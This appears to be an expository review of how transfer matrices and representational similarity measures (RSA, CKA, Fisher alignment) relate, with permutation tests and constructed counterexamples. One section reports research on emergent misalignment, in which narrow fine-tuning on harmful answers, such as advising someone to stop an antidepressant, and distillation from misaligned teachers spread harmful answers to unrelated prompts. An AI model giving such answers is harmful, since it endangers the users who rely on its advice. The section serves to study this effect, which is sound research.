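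When one task is a prerequisite for another, the expected direction of transfer depends on how the researcher measures it. Suppose solving word problems requires addition. If every copy of the network gets a little training on the target task, addition should be a good source for word problems, because a copy trained on addition has already learned one of the steps. If the copies get no target training, word problems may be the better source for addition, because they include practice in adding, whereas sums alone don't teach a network to extract the numbers from a story. A researcher who decides on the direction only after seeing the matrix could count either result as a success.

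A weighted sum of predicted matrices is easier to justify for distances than for transfer scores. Squared Euclidean distances add up over separate groups of features, so if a layer encodes shape and colour separately, its matrix is the sum of the shape matrix and the colour matrix. The weights can't be negative, because adding a feature never brings two inputs closer together. Transfer scores don't have to add up this way, since two shared skills may help no more than one, and one may interfere with the other. Using a weighted sum to predict transfer is therefore itself a hypothesis about how skills combine.

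The same approach works for other kinds of rows and cells. One can predict the row for a combined source, for example that training on two tasks together helps as much as training on the better one alone. One can also predict a probe-transfer matrix from the number of directions in which a network represents truth.

### Two subjects and two operations

In a hypothetical example, the four tasks are summarising and translating medical and legal texts. Transfer is 0.6 between tasks that share an operation, 0.2 between tasks that share a subject and 0.1 between tasks that share neither.

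| Source | Summarise medical | Summarise legal | Translate medical | Translate legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise medical | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Summarise legal | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Translate medical | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.6 |
| Translate legal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |

The operation hypothesis predicts a 1 in the four cells where the operation matches and a 0 in the other eight. Over the 12 off-diagonal cells, this template correlates with the matrix at 0.98. Sharing a subject raises transfer from 0.1 to 0.2 when the operation differs, but the subject template still correlates at −0.33. This is because it groups the 0.6 cells with the 0.1 cells, and that group averages 0.35, which is higher than the 0.2 for tasks with the same subject.

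Regression avoids this problem by fitting both templates at once:

transfer = 0.1 + 0.5 × (same operation) + 0.1 × (same subject).

The fit is exact, but it doesn't show that the two effects add. The matrix contains only three different values and the equation has three coefficients, so any three values would fit equally well. Testing whether the effects add requires pairs of tasks that share both subject and operation. Two separate datasets for each combination would provide these pairs, and the equation predicts a transfer of 0.7 between the two datasets.

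Predicting a task left out of the regression is a better test of the categories. If we leave out legal translation, the six remaining cells give the same three coefficients, which correctly predict all six missing cells. This test matters more as we add templates, because each one improves the fit to the cells used in the regression, even when it describes only noise.

The example also fails the checks for two other hypotheses. A general factor requires two products to be equal, but with the two medical tasks as sources and the two legal tasks as targets, they are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A tree requires the lowest two scores among three tasks to be equal, but the scores among the first three tasks are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With noisy measurements, only the general factor would be easy to rule out.

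Suppose random variation between training runs adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each cell. Two repetitions of the experiment would then correlate at about 0.82, and a perfect hypothesis would correlate with either one at about √0.82, or 0.91. The operation template alone would correlate at about 0.89, which is too close to 0.91 for an experiment of this size to show whether subject also matters.

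### Permuting tasks, not cells

The usual p-value assumes that cells are independent, so it is invalid for transfer matrices, just as it is for dissimilarity matrices. The 12 cells here come from only four trained networks and four target tests, so one bad training run lowers all three cells in its row.

Shuffling the cells one by one makes the same mistake. There are 495 ways to place four 1s among 12 cells, and only one puts them on the four highest values, so the test would give p = 1/495, or about 0.002, which greatly overstates the evidence.

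A valid test shuffles the names of the tasks and moves each task's row and column together. Four tasks have 24 possible orders, but the operation template depends only on how the tasks are paired, and there are only three ways to pair them. The correlations for the three pairings are 0.98, −0.33 and −0.65. The right pairing has the highest correlation, but this would happen one time in three by chance, so p can't be lower than 1/3. Repeating every training run a hundred times would make the cells more precise but wouldn't change this limit.

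Using more tasks lowers the smallest p-value the test can produce. Six tasks can be paired in 15 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.07. Eight tasks can be paired in 105 ways, which lowers it to about 0.01. If the eight tasks combine four operations with two subjects, shuffling them freely scrambles both the subjects and the operations. Testing the effect of operation with subjects held fixed requires shuffling the operations only within a subject, which leaves 24 possible pairings and a lowest p-value of 0.04.

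A low p-value shows only that the grouping is related to transfer, not that the hypothesis is better than a rival. Grouping tasks by subject and grouping them by operation could both give low p-values. Comparing the two hypotheses requires measuring the difference in fit and how it changes when the analysis uses different tasks.

### Harmful answers across domains and tasks

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* applies a larger version of this design to emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. Earlier studies mostly varied the subject of the harmful answers but not the kind of request (the operation), or averaged over many kinds of prompt, so they couldn't separate the effect of subject from that of operation.

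The study calls the subject a domain and the operation a task. Its grid crosses three domains with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Every prompt has a sound answer and a harmful one. In one example, the harmful answer tells someone who feels well that they can simply stop taking an antidepressant. Harmful summaries leave out a passage's warnings.

The team fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 4,100 harmful answers from each combination, then tested them on 400 new prompts from every combination. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled answers. On a sample of 400 answers, the judge agreed with a human 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the task.

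Transfer followed task more than domain in all three models. Advice and tutoring transferred strongly to each other, possibly because answers in both can include direct instructions to the user. A template of 0s and 1s would not show this, so the shared-operation hypothesis probably needs graded values, with advice closer to tutoring than to summarising.

The study presents its matrices as heat maps and does not fit predicted matrices to them. The grid is large enough for a formal test, because its twelve combinations can form four groups of three in 15,400 ways. Shuffling tasks only within each domain still allows 576 arrangements.

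A related experiment in the same study shows why such a test should account for column averages. The team fine-tuned a teacher model on one combination, then trained a student model to match the teacher's next-word probabilities on answers that had passed a filter for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from students based on Qwen3-14B.

| Teacher's fine-tuning data | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
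|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical advice | 44.2 | 87.5 | 28.0 |
| Finance tutoring | 53.0 | 56.8 | 61.3 |

In the top row, the student of the medical tutoring teacher gives more harmful answers on medical advice (74.8%) than on finance tutoring (45.2%), which suggests that domain matters more than task. In the left column, the finance tutoring teacher produces more misalignment on medical tutoring (53.0%) than the medical advice teacher does (44.2%), which suggests that task matters more.

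The comparison down the column is more reliable because it uses the same prompts for both teachers. The comparison along the row also depends on how easily each kind of prompt leads to harmful answers, and medical advice has high values for every teacher. The results for Llama students on finance advice also favour task: 63.5% after a medical advice teacher and 46.0% after a finance critique teacher. These are only a few cells, but they agree with the study's conclusion when the target is the same.

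Some prompts leave more room than others for a harmful but coherent answer. The team had a language model rate 240 prompts in 29 domains on this, without seeing any answers, and balanced the ratings across the four tasks. Misalignment was still typically highest when the test task matched the training task, so these differences between prompts are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### The same grid in an artificial language

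*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also used small networks trained from scratch on an artificial language, to control similarity directly. Each prompt is a sequence of symbols. The domain determines which symbols can occur and what can follow each one, and the task determines which symbols belong in the answer. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last item and the first, and the team arbitrarily called one misaligned.

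In one experiment, fine-tuning a network for ten steps on misaligned answers to one counting task in one domain raised the share of misaligned answers on that task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the training domain. On the other tasks, the share rose by about 0 to 78 points, with the largest rise on another task based on counting. In a larger artificial language with graded similarities, transfer increased with both domain and task similarity, but task similarity had the stronger effect.

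The design favours this result because every prompt begins with a label for its task but none for its domain. A network could learn to give the other answer whenever a particular label appears, and this rule would carry over to every domain. The label can't so easily explain the spread to other tasks, since these have different labels. Removing the task labels, or adding domain labels, would show how much of the difference the labels cause.

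Across six tasks, misalignment also spread further between domains when the network had been more accurate on the task beforehand. This relation was weaker but still present after the team divided the spread by the effect in the training domain. A hypothesis about shared operations may therefore need a separate strength for each task, as in the general-factor hypothesis.

Training in the other direction produced a much flatter pattern. When the team fine-tuned misaligned language models on sound answers, data from almost any domain and task brought misalignment close to zero. This could mean that alignment spreads more generally than misalignment, but differences between sources are too small to see once nearly every cell is close to zero. Stopping training earlier could reveal any differences.

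### What a matrix can't separate

Two hypotheses that predict the same matrix will fit the data equally well, no matter how much the researcher collects. In the grid of harmful answers, for example, each task has its own prompt format. Advice prompts describe a personal situation, while critique prompts include a text to evaluate. "Shared operation" and "shared format" therefore predict the same blocks. New prompts that ask for advice in the format of a critique prompt would make their predictions differ.

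The teacher and student experiments show how such a redesign can work. When one model both writes the answers and supervises the student, the student's misalignment could follow either the teacher or the text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* separated the two by having one model write the answers and another supervise. The pattern of misalignment followed the teacher. With a medical tutoring teacher, the student's misalignment rates on medical tutoring, medical advice and finance tutoring were 65.2%, 74.8% and 45.2% when the teacher wrote the text, and 61.5%, 76.0% and 42.8% when a model misaligned on sports summaries wrote it. When these two models swapped roles, the rates fell to 5.0%, 20.8% and 5.8%.

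Different mechanisms can also produce the same matrix. Training on harmful advice might affect tutoring because the two tasks use the same internal steps, or because it strengthens a general tendency towards harmful answers that tutoring prompts bring out. Transfer scores measure only the effect of training, so choosing between these explanations requires changing the network's activations directly.

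The team tried this in the artificial language. They used the training domain and task to find the main direction in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations. Adding this direction to the aligned network, at five times its natural size, reduced aligned answers from 96% to 23% across all 30 combinations of domain and task. So a single direction can have a broad effect even in a network whose transfer matrix shows clear differences between tasks. But subtracting the direction from the misaligned network raised aligned answers only from 55% to 64%, so it accounts for only part of what fine-tuning changed.

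### Predictions from a trained model

A language model can also supply the predicted matrix. In one project, researchers showed a model a few examples from a source dataset and a question from a target dataset, and trained it to give the answer that a copy fine-tuned on the source would give. The datasets covered 100 areas of slightly harmful advice. The researchers trained the model on all 2,500 source-target pairs from 50 of these areas and kept the other 50 for testing. A judge model then rated how harmful the predicted and real answers were, and the researchers compared the ratings.

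A model with 4 billion weights predicted the ratings better than the same model without this training. It also beat baselines that used real results but ignored either the source or the target. A model with 0.5 billion weights did worse than the baseline that ignored the source. In that smaller model, the choice of source made almost no difference to the real answers, so the column averages left almost nothing more to predict.

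After seeing harmful advice spread in a few examples, a person can easily guess that it will spread to other areas. The researchers wanted to test less predictable cases but couldn't reproduce any in models with up to 14 billion weights. Accurate predictions also wouldn't by themselves identify what two tasks share, but they would still help researchers choose which cells to measure, particularly those where the trained model and a simple hypothesis such as shared operation give different predictions.

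## Proofs and constructed cases in which similarity and transfer come apart

In general, similar representations don't guarantee transfer and dissimilar ones don't rule it out, so RSA can't stand in for a transfer matrix. Two examples with four inputs are enough to show this. They also show why "transfer" needs an exact definition, because keeping an old readout and training a new one can give opposite results on the same representation.

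### Two cases with four corners

A layer with two neurons can represent four inputs as the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). One task is to report the sign of the first coordinate, x₁, and another the sign of the second, x₂. If the networks for both tasks share this layer, their dissimilarity matrices are identical and the RSA score is 1.

A readout for the first task puts all its weight on x₁. On the second task it is right at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and wrong at the other two corners, so it scores 50%, which is chance. A new readout with all its weight on x₂ scores 100%. The RSA score is 1 in both cases, but there is no transfer if the researcher keeps the old readout and perfect transfer if the researcher replaces it. Even a new readout cannot fully solve a third task, deciding whether the two signs match, because no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ gets more than three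 of the four corners right.

The second case keeps the two neurons and adds a third whose activation is 10x₁x₂, which is 10 at two opposite corners and −10 at the other two. The squared distance between neighbouring corners rises from 4 to 404, while the squared distance between opposite corners stays at 8, so the list for the six pairs of inputs changes from (4, 8, 4, 4, 8, 4) to (404, 8, 404, 404, 8, 404). The RSA score is −1, the lowest possible, and linear CKA is 32/√(32 × 160,032), or about 0.014. Both old readouts still score 100% if they give the new neuron a weight of 0.

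The third neuron matters when training data are scarce. Suppose a new readout has to learn the sign of x₁ from only two examples, (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, finds the smallest weights that fit both. With two neurons these weights are (1, 0), which also classify the two unseen corners correctly. With three neurons they are about (0.01, 0, 0.10), and the readout misclassifies both unseen corners because it relies mostly on the third neuron, which had the same sign as x₁ in the two examples. So the distances reflected a real difference in what a readout learns from very little data, although they were a poor guide to what it can do with enough data.

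### One score for two directions

Suppose transfer is 0.8 from A to B and 0.2 from B to A. A symmetric score predicts the same value for both directions. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.5, which is off by 0.3 in each direction. Rescaling the score doesn't help, because any function of it still gives both directions the same value.

The same argument limits how well a symmetric score can fit a whole transfer matrix. If the off-diagonal cells correlate at r with their mirror images (the same two tasks with source and target swapped), no symmetric table can have a correlation higher than √((1 + r)/2) with those cells. Siboni and Rostami found an r of about 0.3 for tasks built from papers on movement, which puts the limit at about 0.81. Noise in the cells accounts for some of the asymmetry, so the limit for the true transfer effects may be higher.

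Transfer may be asymmetric partly because a network that has learned more can be a good source for one that has learned less, without the reverse being true. In the corner networks, the layer with three neurons contains everything needed for all three tasks, including whether the signs match, while the layer with two neurons supports only two of them.

One repair is to add to the similarity score a strength for each source and a sensitivity for each target. This can fit the transfer values of 0.8 and 0.2 exactly, but the added numbers have to come from measured transfer, which the similarity score was supposed to replace. The repair can be tested, because it implies that for any three tasks, the differences between the two directions of transfer sum to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. In the table by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, the differences for social bias, coding and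 factuality are 0.7, 1.7 and 0.6 points, which sum to 3.0, although noise could explain part of that.

### Updates depend on errors as well as activations

In the first corner case, the two tasks differ only in their correct answers, which a table of activations doesn't contain. Sweeney (2026) uses this gap in *The Geometry of Updates* to prove that no measure based only on two networks' representations of a shared set of inputs can determine whether two tasks change the same combinations of readout weights. The theorem covers RSA, CKA and SVCCA.

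This happens because of how a readout learns. For one training example, let a be the list of activations entering the readout and e the list of errors at its outputs. With the usual loss for classification, each error is the probability the network gave an option minus the target value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. The gradient for the weight from neuron i to output k is aᵢeₖ. The gradient for all the weights is a ⊗ e, which lists the product of every activation with every error.

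Sweeney compares two tasks by their Fisher alignment, which is the cosine between their empirical Fisher matrices. A task's empirical Fisher matrix is the outer product of each example's gradient with itself, averaged over examples. The numerator of the cosine is the average of (a·a′)²(e·e′)² over pairs of examples, one from each task, so the alignment is zero when the errors e and e′ are orthogonal in every pair.

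The proof constructs such a case from a readout with four outputs: cat, dog, car and bus. One task uses only the first two and the other only the last two, so each task's errors are 0 on the outputs it doesn't use. For some image, the first task might produce the errors (0.7, −0.7, 0, 0) and the second (0, 0, −0.4, 0.4). The dot product of the two tasks' errors is 0 for every pair of images, even if both tasks use the same network and the same images. The alignment between the tasks is therefore 0, while the alignment of either task with itself is 1. A measure computed only from representations has the same inputs in both comparisons, so it must give them the same score. This means no formula can convert a CKA or RSA score into Fisher alignment.

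Fisher alignment is itself an imperfect guide to transfer, because squaring the gradients removes their signs. Suppose the readout for the two corner tasks has one output for "positive", one for "negative", and weights that start at zero. It gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the errors are always (0.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 0.5), which have the same squares. The tasks therefore have a Fisher alignment of 1, even though the average gradient of one changes only the weights from x₁ and that of the other changes only the weights from x₂. A task and a copy of it with the two labels swapped would also have an alignment of 1, although training on either would undo training on the other.

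Sweeney tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B by changing only the answer words. Each prompt came from one of three language datasets and ended with "The answer is", and the answer words were pairs such as Yes/No, True/False, Correct/Wrong or the reversed No/Yes. The activations at the point of answering depend only on the prompt, so they are identical for every pair. For each pair, the task was to pick which of the other five would be the best source for LoRA fine-tuning. A score based on activations alone can't rank the candidates, so it picks the best source 20% of the time, which is chance. FisherSketch, a fast estimate of Fisher alignment, picked the best source 66.7% of the time, and a score based on errors alone did so 72.2% of the time. With six pairs in each of nine runs, those last two figures are 36 and 39 correct choices out of 54, so the difference is small.

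The experiment's design guaranteed that the activation score would fail, so the informative result is how well the errors predicted the source. The activations also came from the model before fine-tuning, whereas Dwivedi and Roig used RSA to compare networks that had each been trained on their own task. By that point, the errors have changed the weights and may have affected the representation. The experiment doesn't test whether RSA between fine-tuned copies would also fail.

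On natural text, the two kinds of score performed about equally well. With 100 domains and 24 candidate sources for each, FisherSketch chose the best source 45.7% of the time, activations alone 46.3% and errors alone 41.3%, compared with 4.2% for random choice. The first two figures varied by 4 or 5 points between seeds. Activations evidently carry much of the information needed to choose a source when domains differ in their text. In a separate test of small feedforward networks, CKA correlated at 0.77 with Fisher alignment in the readout and at 0.90 with Fisher alignment over the whole network. Although the theorem proves that representation measures can fail, these results suggest that they often don't.

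Sweeney limits the theorem to the readout and to tasks that share a set of outputs. In the cat and car example, the shared network might well serve both tasks perfectly if each task had its own readout, as in the first corner case.

### One function, many representations

The opposite construction keeps the task and changes the representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how far this can go in networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x. Many pairs of weight matrices reach the lowest possible training error, and one can move continuously from one pair to another without changing the outputs on the training data. The paper gives exact formulas for four sets of solutions:

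- all solutions with the lowest error
- those in which the product W₂W₁ is as small as possible
- those in which the hidden activations and readout weights together are as small as possible
- those in which all the weights together are as small as possible.

In the first two sets, the hidden representation is almost arbitrary. For a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers. In the last two sets, the training data determine the inner products between the inputs' hidden representations, so these representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues call them task-specific and the arbitrary ones task-agnostic.

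Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random through the sets of solutions and tracked their RSA scores. If either network was task-agnostic, the score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The score stayed constant if both were task-specific, but it was below 1 for two networks with the same function if one had the smallest weights and the other had the smallest activations and readout. How well one network could be linearly predicted from another also depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two computed the same function.

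Robustness to noise in the weights could explain why real networks would end up with task-specific representations. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs can't explain it in these linear networks, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁ and not on how that product is split between the two layers. With weight noise, an error in W₂ gets multiplied by the hidden activations, and an error in W₁ gets multiplied by W₂, so the expected loss grows with the size of the activations and of W₂. For a single hidden neuron that has to pass its input on unchanged, weights of 1 and 1 give a noise penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while weights of 10 and 0.1 compute the same function with a penalty of 100.01. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to weight noise are exactly those with the smallest activations and readout weights.

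The second corner case has the same drawback. Adding the third neuron raises the squared length of each representation from 2 to 102. Equal noise in every readout weight therefore adds 51 times as much variance to the output, even though the third neuron contributes nothing to either task.

Nonlinear networks can also change their hidden activations without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. They also altered networks in ways that preserve the function exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing weights. These neurons didn't change test error in the absence of noise, but they made it rise faster when noise was added to the weights. Duplicating neurons increased the error less,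 because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

The formulas describe which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. Small initial weights and penalties on large weights both tend to produce task-specific representations, so RSA is more trustworthy for networks trained in those ways. But a task-specific representation doesn't fully determine the function. In the set of solutions with the smallest activations and readout, when the network can fit its targets exactly, the matrix of inner products between activations is the square root of the matrix of inner products between the right answers. Swapping two labels leaves both matrices unchanged, so the representations for the two versions of the task have an RSA score of 1 even though the right answers are opposite.

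### When shared features help

If training leaves only the features a task needs, one can calculate how similarity relates to transfer. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) does the transfer half of this calculation for deep linear networks. Each input is a random list of d numbers, and the correct answer for each task is a weighted sum of those numbers. The angle between the source task's weights and the target task's weights is θ. The source network has very small initial weights and trains on unlimited data. After training, its last hidden layer contains only one feature, the source answer itself.

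A new readout on that frozen layer can only rescale the source answer, so it leaves an error equal to sin²θ of the target's variance, however much target data it gets. A network fully trained on the target would likewise represent only the target answer. Linear CKA between two single features is their squared correlation, here cos²θ. In this model, the error that remains after transfer is therefore exactly 1 − CKA.

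Whether transfer is worthwhile depends on the alternative as well as on the similarity between the tasks. Without noise in the answers, a network trained from scratch on n target examples has an expected error of 1 − n/d until n reaches d. The frozen source is better only while n/d is below cos²θ. If d = 500 and cos θ = 0.8, the CKA is 0.64. Transfer then helps with fewer than 320 target examples and hurts with more, although the similarity between the tasks is the same in both cases.

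Fine-tuning all the weights starts the network from the source's weighted sum, which it keeps in every direction that the target data don't cover. A network trained from scratch has a value close to zero in those directions. The squared distance from the target is 2 − 2cos θ for the source and 1 for zero, so fine-tuning helps when cos θ is above ½. The gain is (1 − n/d)(2cos θ − 1), and it falls to zero once n exceeds d, because the target data then determine the solution.

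The fine-tuning formula contains cos θ rather than cos² θ, so two equally similar sources can have opposite effects. With n = 250, the formula gives a gain of 0.3 when cos θ = 0.8 and a loss of 1.3 when cos θ = −0.8. CKA is 0.64 in both cases, and a new readout on frozen features would perform equally well because it can reverse the sign.

When the training labels are noisy, a network trained from scratch without regularisation overfits the noise so severely near n = d that its error grows without limit. Compared with this baseline, even a source with no relevant features appears to help. Tahir and colleagues found in simulations that regularising the baseline removes this apparent benefit. This is an extreme example of how the choice of baseline can determine whether a transfer score is positive or negative.

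They also tested the theory on small nonlinear networks. The target function came from a network of 100 neurons, and the source function came from the same network with some neurons deleted. The theory roughly predicted the boundary between helpful and harmful transfer, and was more accurate with more target data. The source always had fewer features than the target. In the reverse direction, the source would already contain every feature the target needs, so the theory would predict no lasting error. A symmetric score has to be wrong here too, because it is the same in both directions.

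### What similarity does guarantee

Despite these cases, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that similarity scores have a firm connection to what a readout can do. When linear readouts are trained on two networks to predict the same target, with one number for each input, the inner product of the two sets of predictions measures how much the readouts agree. If this inner product is averaged over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated, and then normalised, the result is linear CKA.

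Let X and Y be the centred activation tables. If only the size of the weights is penalised, the best readout weights are proportional to Xᵀz and Yᵀz, and the predictions are proportional to XXᵀz and YYᵀz. Averaging the inner product of these predictions over z gives ‖XᵀY‖², the numerator of CKA. Penalising the size of the predictions instead of the weights gives ordinary least squares, and the average becomes the mean squared canonical correlation.

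The type of readout matters here because CKA corresponds to ridge regression with a very large penalty, which makes larger predictions along directions of high variance. In the second corner case, the two networks make identical predictions when the target is x₁ or x₂. When the target is whether the signs match, the network with two neurons predicts 0 everywhere, and the other makes predictions 100 times as large as either network does for x₁. That one target dominates the average and lowers CKA to 0.014. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the targets on which two networks agree most and least. A researcher who already knows the task can calculate agreement for that target alone, which here would be perfect for both original tasks.

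The theorem doesn't conflict with Sweeney's, because Harvey and colleagues compare two networks on one target, while Sweeney compares two targets on one network. A CKA of 1 guarantees that new readouts trained with this penalty for the same target will make the same predictions up to scale. It doesn't guarantee that a readout trained for one target will work for another, or that either network's predictions are accurate, since both readouts can make the same errors. The average also gives random labellings of the inputs the same weight as meaningful ones, although real tasks are a small and unusual selection of the possible labellings.

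Procrustes distance is stricter than the average difference between readouts. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference, but that the reverse can fail when the networks differ slightly in many directions. When each network's total variance is scaled to 1, the squared Procrustes distance is at most 2. At a squared distance of 1, the average squared difference between predictions is between 0.5 and 1.5 if the two matrices of inner products differ in effectively two directions. If they differ in fifty, it is between 0.02 and 0.06, so almost all readouts agree despite the large Procrustes distance.

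### Features with little variance and confounded inputs

The large third neuron in the corner example is artificial, but ordinary training also gives features very unequal variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments from 2024 in which a small network learned to output two independent features of its input. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network output both perfectly on new data, but in the last layer before the readout, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

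The easy feature therefore dominates the dissimilarity matrix. When the researchers used RSA to compare this network with others, it looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy feature and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on several easy ones. So the networks with the most similar representations did not always compute the most similar functions.

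Part of the cause is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance. The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several representations that no linear map converts into one another. For instance, networks can draw the intermediate boundaries in different places and still compute whether two signs match. Two networks may then solve the same hard task with different geometry. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and under various forms of regularisation.

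RSA's bias toward high-variance features partly reflects a real difference in transfer, because a new readout learns those features from fewer examples, as the corner case with two training examples showed. RSA may therefore underestimate transfer for a hard feature when target data are plentiful and be more accurate when they are scarce. The experiments compared representations and functions, so they don't test this directly.

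Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a program calculate with encrypted numbers and produce a result that is correct once decrypted. The distances between encrypted numbers reveal almost nothing about the original numbers, so someone analyzing those distances would miss a computation that works perfectly.

The inputs can also produce high similarity between systems that work differently. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) constructed two systems that process points in a plane. One places points according to the straight-line distance between them, and the other according to the angle between them as seen from the origin. The points (1, 1) and (5, 5), for example, are far apart for the first system and identical for the second.

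Dujmović and colleagues placed the points in a dataset of birds and bicycles so that distance and angle rose and fell together, and the two systems had highly correlated geometries. On a dataset of dogs and aeroplanes, where distance and angle did not go together, the correlation was low, although neither system had changed. The researchers call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the dataset a modulation effect. In further studies with brain recordings, they argue that such confounds are likely in practice because the usual image sets have a hierarchy of categories that many different features follow.

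A permutation baseline can't detect the mimic effect, so the researcher has to choose inputs on which the rival features make different predictions. In transfer, similarity measured on the source images may therefore not hold on the target images, where the features could be uncorrelated.

### The arrangement of inputs and the arrangement of neurons

RSA compares the rows of the activation table, which show how the network arranges its inputs. One can also compare the columns, which show how the neurons are arranged by the inputs they respond to. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) call the first view decoding and the second encoding, and argue that RSA and CKA do not capture the second.

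To show this, they trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and gave half of the networks an added loss that pushed hidden neurons to specialise in single digits. Accuracy was about 98.5% with or without it. The first four rows of the table below compare each group with the ordinary networks, averaged over 20 random seeds.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
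| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the arrangement of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The arrangement of neurons changed greatly, and the specialised networks also relied on more separate sets of neurons for each digit.

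Some of this insensitivity is deliberate. The measures ignore rotations so that they can compare networks whose neurons don't match. A researcher who wants to know which neurons perform a computation needs another method, but this limitation doesn't invalidate what RSA shows about the information available to a readout.

The result for blurred digits is more relevant to transfer, because networks with nearly the same geometry on clean images performed differently on blurred ones. The difference is only 3.6 points, and the added loss may have affected robustness in some way other than through specialisation. RSA on the blurred images might also have shown a difference that did not appear in RSA on the clean images.

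Bertram and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they selected small groups of neurons from brain recordings and compared each group with the full population. RSA and CKA scores stayed close to their maximum whether the neurons in a group had varied or similar responses. But in one dataset from the mouse visual cortex, the accuracy of a classifier that labels each input by its nearest neighbours fell from 80% with varied neurons to 20% with similar ones. Distances can therefore be almost perfectly correlated despite small changes in which inputs lie closest together, and these changes may affect a classifier's accuracy.

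## Experiments that measured both similarity and transfer

The constructed cases prove that similarity and transfer can diverge, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary trained networks. Finding out requires measuring both on the same tasks. The first large study to do this compared RSA scores with the transfer results from *Taskonomy*. Two experiments from 2026 ran a harder test, checking whether geometry measured in one network predicts how later fine-tuning will affect that network or another.

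### Choosing a starting network with RSA

Dwivedi and Roig wanted to find good source networks without training any readouts. They took each *Taskonomy* network's representation from the end of its encoder, where a final layer compresses 2,048 channels to 8. The readouts in *Taskonomy* took this layer as input, so RSA compared the same activations that transfer reused. In the encoder's first block, nearly all the tasks had similar representations. The similarity scores fell with depth, and by the last layer the tasks had separated into 2D, 3D and semantic groups. When Dwivedi and Roig compared the tasks' correct answers instead of the activations, the scores were mostly low and the tasks grouped by answer format.

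Transfer values were available for 17 of the tasks. For each target task, Dwivedi and Roig correlated the RSA scores of the candidate sources with how well each source had transferred to that target. The average rank correlation was 0.76. Working one target at a time avoids the problem of asymmetry. The correlation over the whole table was lower, at 0.65. Asymmetry does affect that comparison, which also requires the scores to be on the same scale for every target.

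For someone choosing a network, the more useful result is how well the source with the highest RSA score transferred. It was the best source for 7 of the 17 targets, among the best three for 14 and among the best five for 16. A source picked at random from the other 16 tasks would be the best for about 1 target, among the best three for about 3 and among the best five for about 5. A harder baseline would be to pick any task of the same type as the target, since RSA and transfer group the tasks into roughly the same types. If that rule did nearly as well, the RSA scores would add little to what a person could guess from the task names.

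The second test used a new collection of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC. The task was also new: semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. Dwivedi and Roig trained a small network on this task, computed its RSA score with each *Taskonomy* network, and then used the *Taskonomy* encoders as starting points for full-sized networks. The table lists some of these starting points in order of RSA score. The right-hand column gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect.

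| Starting network's task | Overlap after training on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|
| Object classification | 0.649 |
| Scene classification | 0.653 |
| Occlusion edges | 0.650 |
| Semantic segmentation | 0.649 |
| Autoencoding (reproducing the input) | 0.590 |
| Vanishing point | 0.589 |
| None (random weights) | 0.608 |

The network pretrained on semantic segmentation of indoor scenes was no better a starting point than several others, and RSA had correctly ranked it below them. But the top four results were within half a percentage point of each other, too close for their order to mean much without repeated runs. RSA clearly separated the good starting points from two that were worse than random weights. It did not find a better starting point than the usual default, ImageNet pretraining, for which another team had reported 0.648 with a network of the same kind.

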